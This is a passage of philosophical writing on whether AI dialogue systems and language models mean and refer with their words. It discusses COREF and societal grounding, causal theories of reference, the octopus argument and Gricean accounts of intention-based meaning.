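DeVault and colleagues applied these ideas to dialogue systems. Their rule for the discussion was that we should not deny that a system means what it says on grounds that would also count against its human users. They then considered three conditions that their own system, COREF, does not meet, which might explain why it does not seem to mean square by "square".

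If a speaker has to associate a word with a description that singles out the thing she means, COREF fails, because its rule for "square" tolerates sides of slightly unequal length. But Putnam fails too, because his description of an elm also fits a beech. So does a speaker who believes that no elm reaches 30 metres, because her description leaves out some elms.

A speaker can mean something by a word without being able to reliably recognise instances of it. DeVault and colleagues imagine a version of COREF that identifies squares from sensor data with 90% accuracy, and ask whether that would be enough for it to mean *square*. They answer that the exact figure makes no difference. Any threshold high enough to be interesting would exclude people who cannot tell an elm from a beech by sight, and these people can still ask whether a tree is an elm.

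A person who has never seen an elm, and has only heard other people use the word, may point at a beech and ask "Is that an elm?" We still take him to be asking about elms. This counts against a weaker requirement, in keeping with the causal view of meaning, that a speaker must at least have perceived an instance of what the word refers to.

All three rejections depend on the judgement that an ignorant speaker does mean elm. A critic might say that he only partly means it, and Putnam allowed that someone can partially acquire a word. But partial acquisition concerns how well the speaker has mastered the word. Even if the speaker has a poor grasp of "elm", the botanist who says no has answered his question correctly.

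### Origin and commitment

The ignorant speaker can borrow the meaning of "elm" because others know more, but DeVault and colleagues think that borrowing brings responsibilities. He has to work to keep his use of the word aligned with what others mean by it, which they call societal grounding. Their definition relates an agent A, a symbol S inside the agent, and a meaning M. A has societally grounded S in M if and only if both of the following hold:

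- D1: S means M, for one of two reasons. Either A has perceptually grounded S in instances of M, or A has heard another member of the community, B, use a term by which B in fact meant M, and A uses S to represent what B meant.
- D2: A has a commitment to giving S an active and consistent role in its thinking, both in conversation and in perception. In conversation, A considers S as a possible representation of what other speakers mean by their terms. When someone credibly asserts or implies something that A represents with S, A reconciles it with its own beliefs and perceptual classifiers that use S. In perception, A considers S as a possible representation of what it perceives, and reconciles its perceptual experiences with those beliefs and classifiers in the same way. A has to do this reconciling only as far as its other goals permit.

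One proposal is that an agent means M by a word only if it represents the word's meaning with a symbol that it has societally grounded in M.

D1 is about where the symbol came from, and the agent may know very little about that. If A got "elm" from B, A's symbol stands for elms, not for "whatever B meant", even though all A knows for certain is that its connection to the meaning runs through B. D2 is about what the agent does with the symbol. It applies even to someone who has seen an elm, because after one encounter she may still be badly wrong about which other trees are elms.

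DeVault and colleagues illustrate D2 with an agent that puts the probability that an elm is no more than 30 metres tall at 0.9343. The agent asks a local expert whether a nearby tree is an elm, and the expert says yes. The tree is 32.7 metres tall. The agent might then re-estimate the probability, and it might retrain its perceptual classifier with an image of the tree as a new example of an elm.

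They do not say how to calculate the new estimate, but the simplest method is to count. If the agent had based its figure on 137 elms, of which 128 were no more than 30 metres tall, the probability would be 128/137, or 0.9343. With the new tree it becomes 128/138, or about 0.9275. In their terms, the agent's symbol means elm throughout, and the agent understands more about what it means as its beliefs come closer to the truth and its classifier becomes more accurate.

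### The square that was not there

A conversation about four objects on a screen prompted the definition. COREF's task was to get the user to pick out one of them, a solid red rectangle, and it began by calling it a square. The user asked whether it meant a rectangle, and COREF answered no. The user then asked which square it meant, and COREF replied "the square". When the user said that there was no square, COREF did not address the remark and said that the square was solid.

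COREF ignored the remark because it could interpret only clarification questions and moves in the object identification task. DeVault and colleagues conclude that COREF does not mean square because it lacks the commitment that D2 requires. It did nothing about the conflict when the user flatly contradicted the way it applied the word. They do not attribute the failure to its inaccurate rule, its limited ability to recognise squares or its lack of perceptual experience, since a person could have the same limitations with "elm" and still mean elm.

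Footnotes by DeVault and colleagues complicate this diagnosis. COREF implemented neither perceptual grounding nor meaning borrowing, so they find it very hard to say what its symbol means, if anything. COREF therefore also fails D1, and it would not have meant square even if it had responded to the user. This is why the conversation cannot show that the missing commitment alone was to blame. We could say that COREF borrowed the word "square" from the programmers who chose it, but this would invite Searle's complaint that the meaning belongs only to the programmers.

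For their improved dialogue, they accordingly suppose that COREF has already borrowed the meaning of "square" from one of its users. When the user says that there is no square, the improved system would do the following:

1. It uses its own symbol for "square" to represent the user's remark, and infers that the red rectangle is not a square.
2. This conflicts with its rule, which classifies the rectangle as a square.
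3. It opens a side task for resolving the conflict and asks the user whether the solid object isn't a square.
4. The user says no. The system accepts the answer and adjusts the tolerance in its rule.
5. It returns to the original task, and says that the object is not a square but is the solid one.

COREF already had much of what this required. It recorded the tasks under way and the facts both sides had agreed on, and it could interpret and answer questions. DeVault and colleagues proposed adding a new kind of task, in which the two sides negotiate about facts, and the grammar to support it. But the system can infer from the correction only that its tolerance was too large, not by how much.

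DeVault and colleagues never built the improved system. The implemented COREF ignored the correction, and they mark everything after that point in the improved dialogue as hypothetical. They also report no user study, although their argument depends on when people would say that a system means something. They predict that users will be more comfortable saying so as techniques for societal grounding improve. An experimenter could test this by letting people talk to both versions and then asking them what the system meant by "square". A third version that politely accepts every correction but never changes its rule could help show whether people are judging the system's commitment or only its politeness.

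The reasoning also has a gap. Under the condition DeVault and colleagues propose, an agent without societal grounding does not mean M. It does not follow that an agent with societal grounding does mean M, yet they claim that a system that carried out the process robustly would deserve to be described as meaning M. Searle could object that he might follow D2 by hand in his room, revising his records whenever someone passed him a correction, and still understand nothing. Their best answer is that we attribute meaning to one another on the basis of such conduct, and that it would be unfair to ask more of a machine. This defends our practice of attributing meaning but does not address Searle's question of whether the attribution would be true.

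### Whether the definition is circular

D1 explains how one speaker comes to mean elm by assuming that another speaker already did. DeVault and colleagues acknowledge that their account makes societal grounding and meaning depend on each other. They reply that a chain of borrowing ends with an expert, who relies on her perceptual experience of elms, rather than on what others mean, for the meaning of her own word. In their sense, anyone can become an expert if other speakers choose to borrow from her.

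This makes the definition recursive, but not viciously circular. We can define an ancestor as a parent or an ancestor's parent, and the definition works even though it uses the word "ancestor", because it starts from parents. DeVault and colleagues also draw a comparison with family. A woman is your great-grandmother because of past events involving several people, and similarly, you mean elm because of past events involving other speakers.

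D2 raises a further difficulty. It requires even an expert to consider her symbol as a possible representation of what other speakers mean, but the first person to have a word for elms had nobody else's word to consider. The definition can handle this case if D2 requires only a readiness to take account of other people's words, which she could have had before anyone else used a word for elms.

It is harder to say what her symbol came to mean when she first encountered an elm. She saw an elm, but she also saw a tree and a plant. This is the same problem as with the white, flat sheet of paper, and D1 does not solve it, because it refers only to grounding a symbol "in instances of M". For "water", Putnam appealed to the properties that matter, and added that what matters depends on people's interests. That helps with human speakers, who have interests before they have a word for elms, but for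 a machine we would also have to say what its interests are.

Some chains do not end in perception. No one becomes an expert on capitals, for instance, just by looking at cities. Even with "square", a definition in terms of equal sides and right angles settles what counts as a square more exactly than any sample could. DeVault and colleagues limit their account to things people can perceive, though they hope it will help explain talk about things nobody has perceived. Kripke allowed that a description can fix what a name refers to at its baptism. If D1 allowed the same, it would cover many more words. Experts would then need an accurate description, but the people who borrowed the word from them still would not.

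### When users disagree

In the improved dialogue, the user happens to be right about squares. D2 offers some protection against users who are wrong, because it covers only what people credibly assert. A system need not change its rule for someone who jokingly insists that triangles are squares. But D2 doesn't specify what makes an assertion credible, and a system may need to know a fair amount about squares to judge whether an assertion about them is credible.

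Two users may also sincerely apply the same word in different ways. DeVault and colleagues present this as an open problem for engineers, since the system has to decide whether the word has two meanings or one of the users is mistaken. They suggest it could ask about every unexpected use, or go along with what people do and combine the evidence into a single model.

They argue, however, that such disagreements don't leave a symbol's meaning unsettled, because an actual chain of events connects each symbol to its meaning, whether or not the system can trace it. If a British user and a Canadian user talk about a "boot", the chains behind their words lead to different things, and the system needs two symbols. If Burge's patient tells the system that arthritis can occur in the thigh and his doctor denies it, the chains behind their words lead to the same disease, and the patient is wrong. He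 would still be wrong if most of the system's other users shared his confusion.

This answer works best when each symbol has a single source. A system might use one symbol to represent what thousands of users mean by a word, and D1 requires only that the system has heard some speaker who meant M. If its users meant different things, the same symbol could satisfy D1 for several meanings at once. We could revise the answer to say that a symbol means whatever most of its sources meant, or that it has no definite meaning until the system has sorted out its sources. On either view, having a history is no longer enough to give every symbol a definite meaning.

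A single speaker's history with a word can also support two different meanings. Suppose a park keeper learned the word "elm" from a botanist but has applied it to beeches for years. What DeVault and colleagues say about experts suggests that she means elm as long as she relies on what the botanist meant, and would mean beech only if she relied on her own experience instead.

Lassiter, who writes on externalism and sociolinguistics, contrasts two conceptions of language. On a communal conception, a language exists independently of its speakers, so they can be wrong about it. On an individualist conception, "incorrect usage" is a murky social concept. DeVault and colleagues draw on both, holding that a speaker can be wrong about a word but explaining this by her links to a network of local authorities, and not necessarily by a single shared language called English. Their account therefore offers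 little help with words that have no recognised authorities, such as "weed", since a botanist can identify a dandelion but cannot tell us whether it is a weed.

### A speaker who rejects every correction

Suppose a man calls a beech in his street an elm, and rejects correction from a botanist, his neighbours and a field guide. If D2 requires him to accept correction, he does not mean elm by "elm". But then he and the botanist are not disagreeing, because only she is talking about elms. This seems wrong, since he is obviously mistaken about elms. Requiring this would also break the rule that DeVault and colleagues set themselves, because they would be denying meaning to COREF on grounds that also count against an ordinary human being.

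They do not discuss such a person, but D2 requires him only to reconcile what he hears with what he believes, which he can sometimes do without giving in. If he listens to the botanist and concludes that she is thinking of a different tree, he has reconciled her remark with his beliefs by rejecting it. People can hold very odd views about a thing and still be thinking about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Burge later argued that someone can have thoughts about sofas even if he has a radically non-standard theory of what sofas are.

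Some stubborn speakers do change what they mean. Suppose the man says that he doesn't care which trees botanists call elms, and that this tree is what he calls an elm. Like Kripke with his aardvark, he has kept the word but no longer intends to use it as others do. It would then be hard to justify holding him to the botanists' standard, and he makes no mistake about elms when he calls the beech an "elm".

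The hardest case is a man who insists that he is talking about the same trees as everyone else, yet dismisses every correction without considering it. The best reply for DeVault and colleagues is that people can have a commitment and fail to honour it, as a debtor who never pays still owes the money. The man is answerable to what others know about elms because he claims to be talking about the trees they call by that name, a claim that COREF did not make and could not have made.

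If this is right, however, a transcript in which a system ignores a correction does not prove that the system lacks the commitment. DeVault and colleagues could say that COREF lacked it because they knew how the program worked and knew that it ignored every remark of this kind. Someone who saw only the conversation could have taken COREF for a stubborn speaker who meant square and was wrong.

Another option is to let the word's origin settle what the man means, and to treat D2 as a standard for using the word responsibly. Putnam's remarks about the snowball favor this option, since "tiger" applied to tigers even when the speaker had no idea what tigers were like. But he also thought that a person could use a word so oddly that we would no longer give it its standard application. *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* gives commitment a larger role, basing the norms for a speaker's words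 on her commitment to making her beliefs and uses of each word consistent. The stubborn man believes that this tree is an elm, but also that he is talking about the same trees as the botanist. On this view, he presumably still means elm if making these beliefs consistent would require him to give up the first.

DeVault and colleagues say that factors outside the speaker always determine the facts about meaning, and that the speaker's commitment justifies us in attributing meaning to her. But their condition makes both origin and commitment necessary for meaning anything at all. The case of the stubborn man gives us some reason to separate the two. If a word's origin is enough to settle what it applies to, a system could refer to elms without ever having responded to a correction, provided it got the word "elm" from people in the right way.

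## Whether training text passes reference on to a chatbot's words

A language model gets the word "elm" from text, much of it by people who were writing about elms. A model that has only processed text has had no contact with the trees. If a word's origin determines what it refers to, we need to know whether getting the word from text is enough for the model's "elm" to refer to elms.

The best-known argument that training text does not pass reference on to a chatbot's words comes from two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects those forms to something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

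Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never been on land and at first knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself. It handles small talk well. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a few sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail.

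This prediction now looks wrong, because current chatbots readily give sensible advice about bears. But the main point does not depend on whether the octopus makes a mistake. According to Koch's summary in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, even an octopus that perfectly simulated people's use of "coconut" would not know what the word meant, because it could not connect the word with anything on land.

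Mandelkern and Linzen reply to a simpler argument of the same kind, that a language model's words cannot refer to anything because the model has only strings of symbols to go on, and the arrangement of symbols does not determine what they refer to. They note that Bender and Koller asked a slightly different question, whether a model can learn how words relate to the world. A word can refer to something even if its user has never learned what that is, as with Putnam's "elm". Even if the octopus knows nothing about coconuts, that alone doesn't show that its word "coconut" fails to refer to them.

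### The history of a name

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a model trained on the same mistaken text about Peano that Luke, the logic student, read. The model then outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". The argument that this is a false sentence about Peano, and not a meaningless pattern like the ants' tracks, has roughly five steps:

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, although his only substantial belief about Peano is false.
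2. So it is not Luke's knowledge or experience that connects the name to Peano. The connection is the name's history. Luke got the name from people whose use of it leads back to Peano.
3. The training text has a history of the same kind. It consists of strings that people used to refer to things, and it has this history whether or not the model can find out about it.
4. The model's use of "Peano" leads back through this text to Peano in the right way.
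5. Therefore "Peano" in the model's output refers to Peano.

The third step is a reply to the argument from form. Even if symbols alone do not determine what they refer to, the history of the symbols in the training text can. Similarly, the name Luke uses refers to the person its history actually leads back to, even though Luke wrongly believes that this person proved incompleteness.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved. They say only that chatbots appear to use language in ordinary ways, which makes them look more like Luke than like the ants. They also leave open whether the model itself, as distinct from its words, refers to anything. In their preprint, the central question was whether a language model belongs to a linguistic community. In the published version, it is whether the right kind of causal chain connects the model's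 words to things. This is an improvement, because such a chain might reach a machine that nobody would call a member of the community.

They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and turns his brainwaves into messages. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably say that Izzy is talking about Peano. The case gives good reason to think that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. However, Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so we assume that he also intends to use words as his correspondents do. The case therefore does not show that a system without any intentions could refer.

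### An aardvark called Napoleon

A causal chain does not always preserve reference. In Kripke's example, someone gives the emperor Napoleon's name to a pet aardvark. The name's history leads back to the emperor, but "Napoleon is hungry" is now about the aardvark. Kripke therefore requires that a borrower intend to keep the reference, which Luke does without thinking about it. A language model seems to fail this condition if it has no intentions. Koch quotes the philosopher Fintan Mallory, who similarly objects that whatever chain connects a chatbot's output to its training text, the machine did not establish it by intentionally repeating anything.

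Mandelkern and Linzen reply that an implicit intention to go along with the community's use of a name would be enough. We can ascribe this intention even to a child who could not say anything coherent about reference. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, since Luke's belief fits Gödel. Nor does the speaker need to think explicitly about how her community uses the name, because successful speakers often don't.

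They leave open whether language models have this much. People say that a robot arm intends to pick up a cup, but real intentions might require consciousness or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen cite Gary Ostertag's manuscript *Large language models and externalism about reference* (2024) for the view that models do not intend to refer in line with their speech community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that deference to other speakers can replace intentions. They accept that someone can pass on a remark without knowing what it meant, and that its meaning then depends on what the original speaker intended, but they think this is rare.

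Koch tries to explain how a chatbot's words could refer without appealing to the machine's intentions. He assumes that language models have no mental states and asks what Kripke's condition is for. People mostly use names automatically, so requiring them to intend to conform to earlier use every time would be too strict. Koch argues that once someone has acquired a name, she only has to avoid forming an intention to use it differently. A model that cannot form intentions meets this requirement trivially.

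Acquiring a name takes more, because something has to ensure that the newcomer's use continues the earlier use. A person can do this by intending to use the name for the same thing as the people they learned it from. Koch thinks the design of the training does this for a language model, since developers build models to use words just as the training text uses them. On Koch's view, this also rules out the deliberate departures that Kripke wanted to exclude, such as giving the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark.

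*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, objects that this misdescribes training. It argues that internet posts serve only as data about which words are likely to follow which, just as someone could count how often "and" occurs in a philosopher's books without regard to what the books mean. The essay supports this description partly with ChatGPT's own answers about how it works. Those answers are weak evidence, since in one of them ChatGPT attributes its answers to published documentation, not introspection, but the description of training as prediction is broadly correct.

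The comparison with counting goes too far, though. Kant's subject made little difference to how often he wrote "and", but the words that appear near "Peano" depend heavily on what people are writing about. "Turin" appears there because Peano taught in Turin. If he had taught in Bologna, people would have written that instead, and a model trained on their texts would probably give Bologna as the answer. The model's use of the name therefore depends on facts about Peano, through the people who referred to him.

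Dependence alone is not enough for reference, since umbrella sales depend on the rain without referring to it. Koch must also claim that training continues people's practice of referring to Peano, not just the pattern of their words. He can reply that the intention in Kripke's condition does not create the reference either. The name already refers to someone when the new speaker hears it, and her intention only keeps her from breaking the chain. If that is all the intention does, another mechanism that keeps the chain unbroken may work just as well.

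Externalism then has the odd consequence that a word can refer to different things in the outputs of two identical models. Suppose engineers on Earth and on Twin Earth each train a model on texts from before 1750, and the two collections match letter for letter. If the training runs are also identical, the models will be exactly alike, but "water" will refer to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must also reject Putnam's verdict about the two human speakers, who were exact duplicates too.

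Koch goes too far when he says that the way models are built prevents cases like the aardvark. A user can tell a chatbot that her aardvark's name is Napoleon and ask for a birthday poem. If "Napoleon" in the poem refers to anything, it refers to the aardvark. Koch can explain this, because he allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message and use it with the user's reference for the rest of the chat. But then a chatbot's words can get their reference either from the training text or from the conversation, and a complete theory has to include a rule for which source determines the reference when the two conflict.

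### The source of the information

Reference can also shift when everyone intends to preserve it. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island, although he meant to use it as others did. By Kripke's condition, "Madagascar" should still refer to part of the mainland. Evans proposed in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973) that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it. For "Madagascar", that source is now the island.

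Evans was thinking of people's beliefs. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend the view that AI systems' words can refer. They recommend removing from externalist theories whatever is specific to human beings, so that a more general pattern remains. Koch applies this method to Evans. He suggests that in a language model, the information associated with a name is data about the words that tend to surround it. These data come from people's texts, so on his account the name refers to the dominant source of the information those people associated with it.

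This principle and the history of the name can give different referents. The only information Luke has is that somebody proved arithmetic incomplete, and this arguably comes from Gödel, who proved it. If Gödel is its dominant source, Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel, and his message is true. This difficulty does not arise for a model trained on many texts about Peano, because most of the information accompanying the name in those texts comes from Peano himself.

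Names that many people share cause more trouble. Millions of men are called Muhammad, and the dominant source of what a model associates with the name is presumably the Prophet of Islam. But if a chatbot outputs "Muhammad beat George Foreman in Kinshasa", the sentence is about the boxer Muhammad Ali. If a user wants help with a letter to her neighbour Muhammad, the letter is about a man who may appear nowhere in the training text.

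A defender of the principle can reply that only the information the model uses for this occurrence of the name counts, not everything it has stored. This is reasonable, since models compute different vectors for the same word in different contexts. The information about the neighbour would then come from the user's message. But the principle now needs a rule for matching information to occurrences, and it may give no answer for a sentence with no context, such as "Muhammad was a generous man".

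### Naming practices and functions

Evans gave a different account in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), where he argued that a name belongs to a practice that a community maintains. Some people, whom he called producers, know the name's bearer, can recognise him and add new information about him. Others, the consumers, rely on information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle".

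On Evans's account, a text-only model could be a consumer of all the names it takes from its training text. It evidently stores much of the information in circulation about the people named, because it can answer questions about them and rephrase its answers on request. The account also accommodates part of Bender and Koller's worry, since consumers depend on other people who have dealt with the thing named. But Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Anyone who extends his account to a machine without intentions must drop or replace this requirement.

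Millikan's theory of function requires less of the speaker. She holds that people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. An occurrence of the word gets its meaning from belonging to this line of reproduction, whatever the speaker has in mind. The ants' marks do not belong to the line, because the usefulness of the name "Peano" has nothing to do with where the ants walked. That usefulness does help explain why a language model outputs the name, since the model learned from texts in which people used it.

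However, the same is true of a much cruder program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before, and so outputs "Peano" after "Giuseppe". A defender can say that a large language model has picked up far more of the circumstances in which people find the name useful, but this is a difference of degree, and it is unclear how much is enough. The defender could instead accept that the crude program's "Peano" also refers to Peano, but then reference would require very little.

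### What the designers intended

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's chain but still concludes that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false, because their meaning comes from the designers' intentions. The essay describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and get automatic messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind when a message goes out, but each message refers to one of them in particular, because he once filled in a form and because the bank and its customers share a general intention that such names refer to the right customers. Similarly, a thermostat's display can state the true temperature because its makers designed it to. The essay argues that ChatGPT's designers meant it to give true answers to questions, and that they succeeded.

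The bank's general intention could not single out one of the two Samuels without the form. The intentions of ChatGPT's designers are just as general, and most of the designers need not have heard of Peano. Something else must connect the name to him, and the training text is the only plausible candidate. The essay concedes that the meaning of a chatbot's output depends on people having written that text intentionally. But it says that ChatGPT treats names more or less as descriptions, which can be very detailed.

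This brings back the problem Luke was supposed to illustrate. A model trained only on the mistaken article would treat "Peano" as a description of the man who proved arithmetic incomplete. That man is Gödel, so the model's false sentence would count as true. The designers could prevent this by intending names in the output to refer to whatever people use them to refer to, but then the history of each name would again determine its reference. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a supplement to Koch's. If Kripke's condition requires somebody to intend to preserve the reference of names, perhaps the designers intended it on the machine's behalf. Searle could accept this, since he thought that any meaning in a computer's symbols came from programmers and users.

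### Names that a chatbot makes up

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald discuss a view they call bibliotechnism, on which a language model resembles a photocopier more than a speaker. A photocopied page is meaningful because someone wrote the original, and the copier does not have to intend anything. Language models also produce new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that even these can inherit their meaning from the human text behind them. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald hold that language models do not belong to our speech communities, but that the models' words refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data are intelligible.

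Lederman and Mahowald then argue that new names made up by a model pose a difficulty for the copying view. Suppose a chatbot retells the French Revolution with invented names and calls Robespierre "Marion Starlight". It outputs "Marion Starlight died on the guillotine in 1794", which seems to be a true sentence about Robespierre. But nobody had called him that before, so the chatbot had no earlier use of the name to copy. If the chatbot had intentions, the name could easily be explained as referring to Robespierre because the chatbot intended it to. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this explanation is open to people who hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well.

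Stone and Stojnić reply that the text is about Robespierre whatever its producer intended. This fits their general view that even a person's words can mean something other than what the person has in mind, as the doctor's instruction to the nurse did.

Their reply is most plausible if the conversation connects the new name with the old one. Koch allows that a language model could in principle introduce a name with a description, and that users could then adopt it. If the chatbot first outputs "I will call Robespierre Marion Starlight", and "Robespierre" already refers to Robespierre, the sentence can give the new name the same reference. The invented name then doesn't need a history of its own, because its reference depends on the histories of the words that introduce it.

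We cannot explain the reference this way if the chatbot never indicates whom the name stands for. Robespierre and his ally Saint-Just died on the guillotine on the same day, so "Marion Starlight died on the guillotine in July 1794" could be about either man. If a human novelist had written that sentence, we could ask her which of them she meant. If a chatbot wrote it and nothing in its text or the conversation favours either man, Stone and Stojnić would have to say that the name does not definitely refer to one of them. That may be right, but it would show that an intention can sometimes supply a reference that a text alone lacks.

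### An objection to externalism itself

All these answers assume that words can refer to things in the world. Baggio and Murphy reject this assumption in *On the referential capacity of language models*, their reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. They hold that people, rather than words, refer to things. They are internalists, who think a word's meaning depends on the mind of its user. In their view, a word is something like an instruction to the brain systems we use for thinking and planning.

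Some of Baggio and Murphy's objections do not require internalism. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss names and words for natural kinds, such as "Peano" and "water", but do not say how far their argument extends. Baggio and Murphy doubt that the histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to things in the world in the same way. They also ask what place "here" could refer to in a language model's output. Koch extends his argument to "gold", "money" and even "point guard", a position in basketball, arguing that people can use examples to fix what such words apply to. This covers much of the vocabulary but not "here", because a chatbot could have learned that word's history perfectly and still have no obvious location.

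Baggio and Murphy also object that language models process tokens, which often are not words and so cannot have a word's history. GPT-4's tokeniser, for instance, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". This is less of a problem than it seems. The metal letters a typesetter uses to print the name "Peano" do not refer to anybody, but the printed name does. Similarly, whether a chatbot's word refers depends on whether the whole word in the output continues people's use of it.

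They then imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences, and as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think such a model would obviously have no philosophical significance. But externalists can agree that its words would not refer, because no one ever used those trails to refer to anything. The example therefore supports the claim that the history of the training text matters.

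Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that the difference between Luke's message and the ants' tracks lies in the reader's mind, in her suspicion that Luke wanted to refer to someone. Both present her with the same marks, and for all she knows, a virus on her phone could have produced the message. An externalist can reply that this confuses whether someone wrote the message with how she finds out. If a virus produced it, she was wrong to suppose that Luke had told her anything, even if it was natural to suppose so.

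Baggio and Murphy still want to call a chatbot's statements true or false. If "Peano" in a chatbot's biography of Peano had nothing to do with any real person, they point out, nobody could sort its true claims from its false ones. They suggest that a chatbot's text is about whatever it would have been about if a human had written it, even though the chatbot cannot refer to anything. A summary of physics papers would then be about electrons, and we could check its claims about them.

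For "Madrid is the capital of Spain", this gives the same practical result as externalism. The sentence is about Madrid, and we can check it on a map. It works less well where human authors could have meant different things. If a person had written the sentence about Marion Starlight, it would have been about Robespierre or Saint-Just, depending on whom that person had in mind. In this case, the comparison with a human author relies on an intention that, according to Baggio and Murphy, the chatbot cannot have.

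## Whether words need a speaker's intention to have meaning

A novelist who wrote about Marion Starlight could tell us whether she meant Robespierre or Saint-Just. Some philosophers think that every meaningful sentence needs an intention behind it, even one as plain as "Madrid is the capital of Spain". This idea goes back to the British philosopher Paul Grice. If it is right, the history of a chatbot's words is not enough to make them meaningful.

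### Grice's analysis

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) contrasted two ways in which things mean something. If a child's spots mean measles, the child has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has made a mistake and there are empty seats. Grice wanted to explain what a person does when he means something as the conductor does.

Meaning something takes more than trying to make someone believe it. A man who leaves his enemy's handkerchief near the scene of a murder may make a detective suspect the enemy, but he has not told the detective anything. Nor is it enough that the audience notices the intention. When Herod presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wanted her to believe that John was dead and to realise that he wanted this. But the head itself showed that John was dead, whatever she thought Herod intended.

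Grice then compared a photograph with a drawing. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X, he will become suspicious, just as he would if he had found the photograph by accident. A drawing of the same scene will have this effect only if he thinks that the person who drew it wants to inform him and isn't just doodling. Grice held that the person with the drawing means something by it and the person with the photograph does not. On his analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends all of the following:

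1. The utterance will have some effect on an audience, such as making them believe something.
2. The audience will recognise that she intends this effect.
3. Their recognising it will help to bring the effect about.

This is an analysis of speaker meaning, but Grice also wanted it to explain what words and sentences mean. He was sympathetic to the view that what a sign means in general depends on what its users mean by it on particular occasions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* presents this as the basic idea of his theory. As a first attempt, he equated a sentence's general meaning with what "people" intend to bring about by using it, though he admitted that "people" was vague.

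This does not imply that everyone who produces a sentence must intend something by it. "Elm" could mean elm because English speakers generally use it to tell one another about elms, even if a particular occurrence of the word has no such intention behind it. Grice noticed a similar case. When a traffic light turns red, the change means that traffic is to stop, but it would be odd to say that anybody, even the town council, meant this by that particular change. He still thought the meaning had something to do with somebody's intentions.

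Later philosophers tied meaning more closely to the individual occasion, and Stone and Stojnić explain how their views combine. David Kaplan held that a speaker's intention determines which word she has uttered. English has two words spelled "racket", one for sports equipment and one for noise. On Kaplan's view, someone who writes "He noticed a weird racket in the closet" has used whichever word she intended. Kaplan also held that the speaker's intention determines what "that" stands for in "That goes back there". If these views are right, we cannot even say which words a machine without intentions has produced, let alone what they mean.

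### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić set out the difficulty as three claims, at least one of which must be false:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. An utterance is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that chatbots' output is meaningless. Cappelen and Dever, in their more recent *Going Whole Hog*, credit ChatGPT with intentions and describe it as a linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with human beings. Stone and Stojnić think chatbots' output is meaningful even though chatbots probably have no communicative intentions, so they reject the claim that meaning requires such intentions. We can test that claim without deciding what happens inside a chatbot, because it also applies to people.

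### Bats, glasses and boots

The sentence "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about an animal or about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that a woman called Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the animal and says this sentence. Everyone else can see that it is actually a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally take her to be talking about the equipment. Her sentence would be true if it meant that, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. This suggests that "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to.

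They add that it would be strange for Sita to utter the sentence if she knew only that the thing was one or the other. Unless she is passing on what someone else said, she needs to have one of the two meanings in mind.

Pronouns raise the same problem. Consider "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman may be wearing the glasses, and either may own them, so there are four readings even if nobody else is involved. Most readers will think of Maya in her own glasses. But if they know that Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, they may well think of Sita instead. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, only the speaker's intention can settle which reading is correct. On their view, if a language model output these sentences without any intentions, there would be no fact about what the second sentence meant, and the model would not have asserted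 anything.

In their view, "Malik is quite tall" also needs a speaker's intention. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, the sentence is true if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. The speaker's intention also determines whether British or Canadian conventions apply to "There is something in the boot".

One might accept all this and still think that a sentence without ambiguous or context-dependent words needs no intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore extend the argument to all words, in roughly these steps:

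1. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves.
2. Conventions give them meaning, but conventions are arbitrary. Infinitely many possible languages could use the same marks with different meanings.
3. Something must therefore settle which conventions apply to a particular utterance.
4. The speaker's intentions settle this, together with her beliefs about what the words mean and how others will understand them.
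5. An utterance without such intentions and beliefs therefore has no meaning, whatever words it seems to contain.

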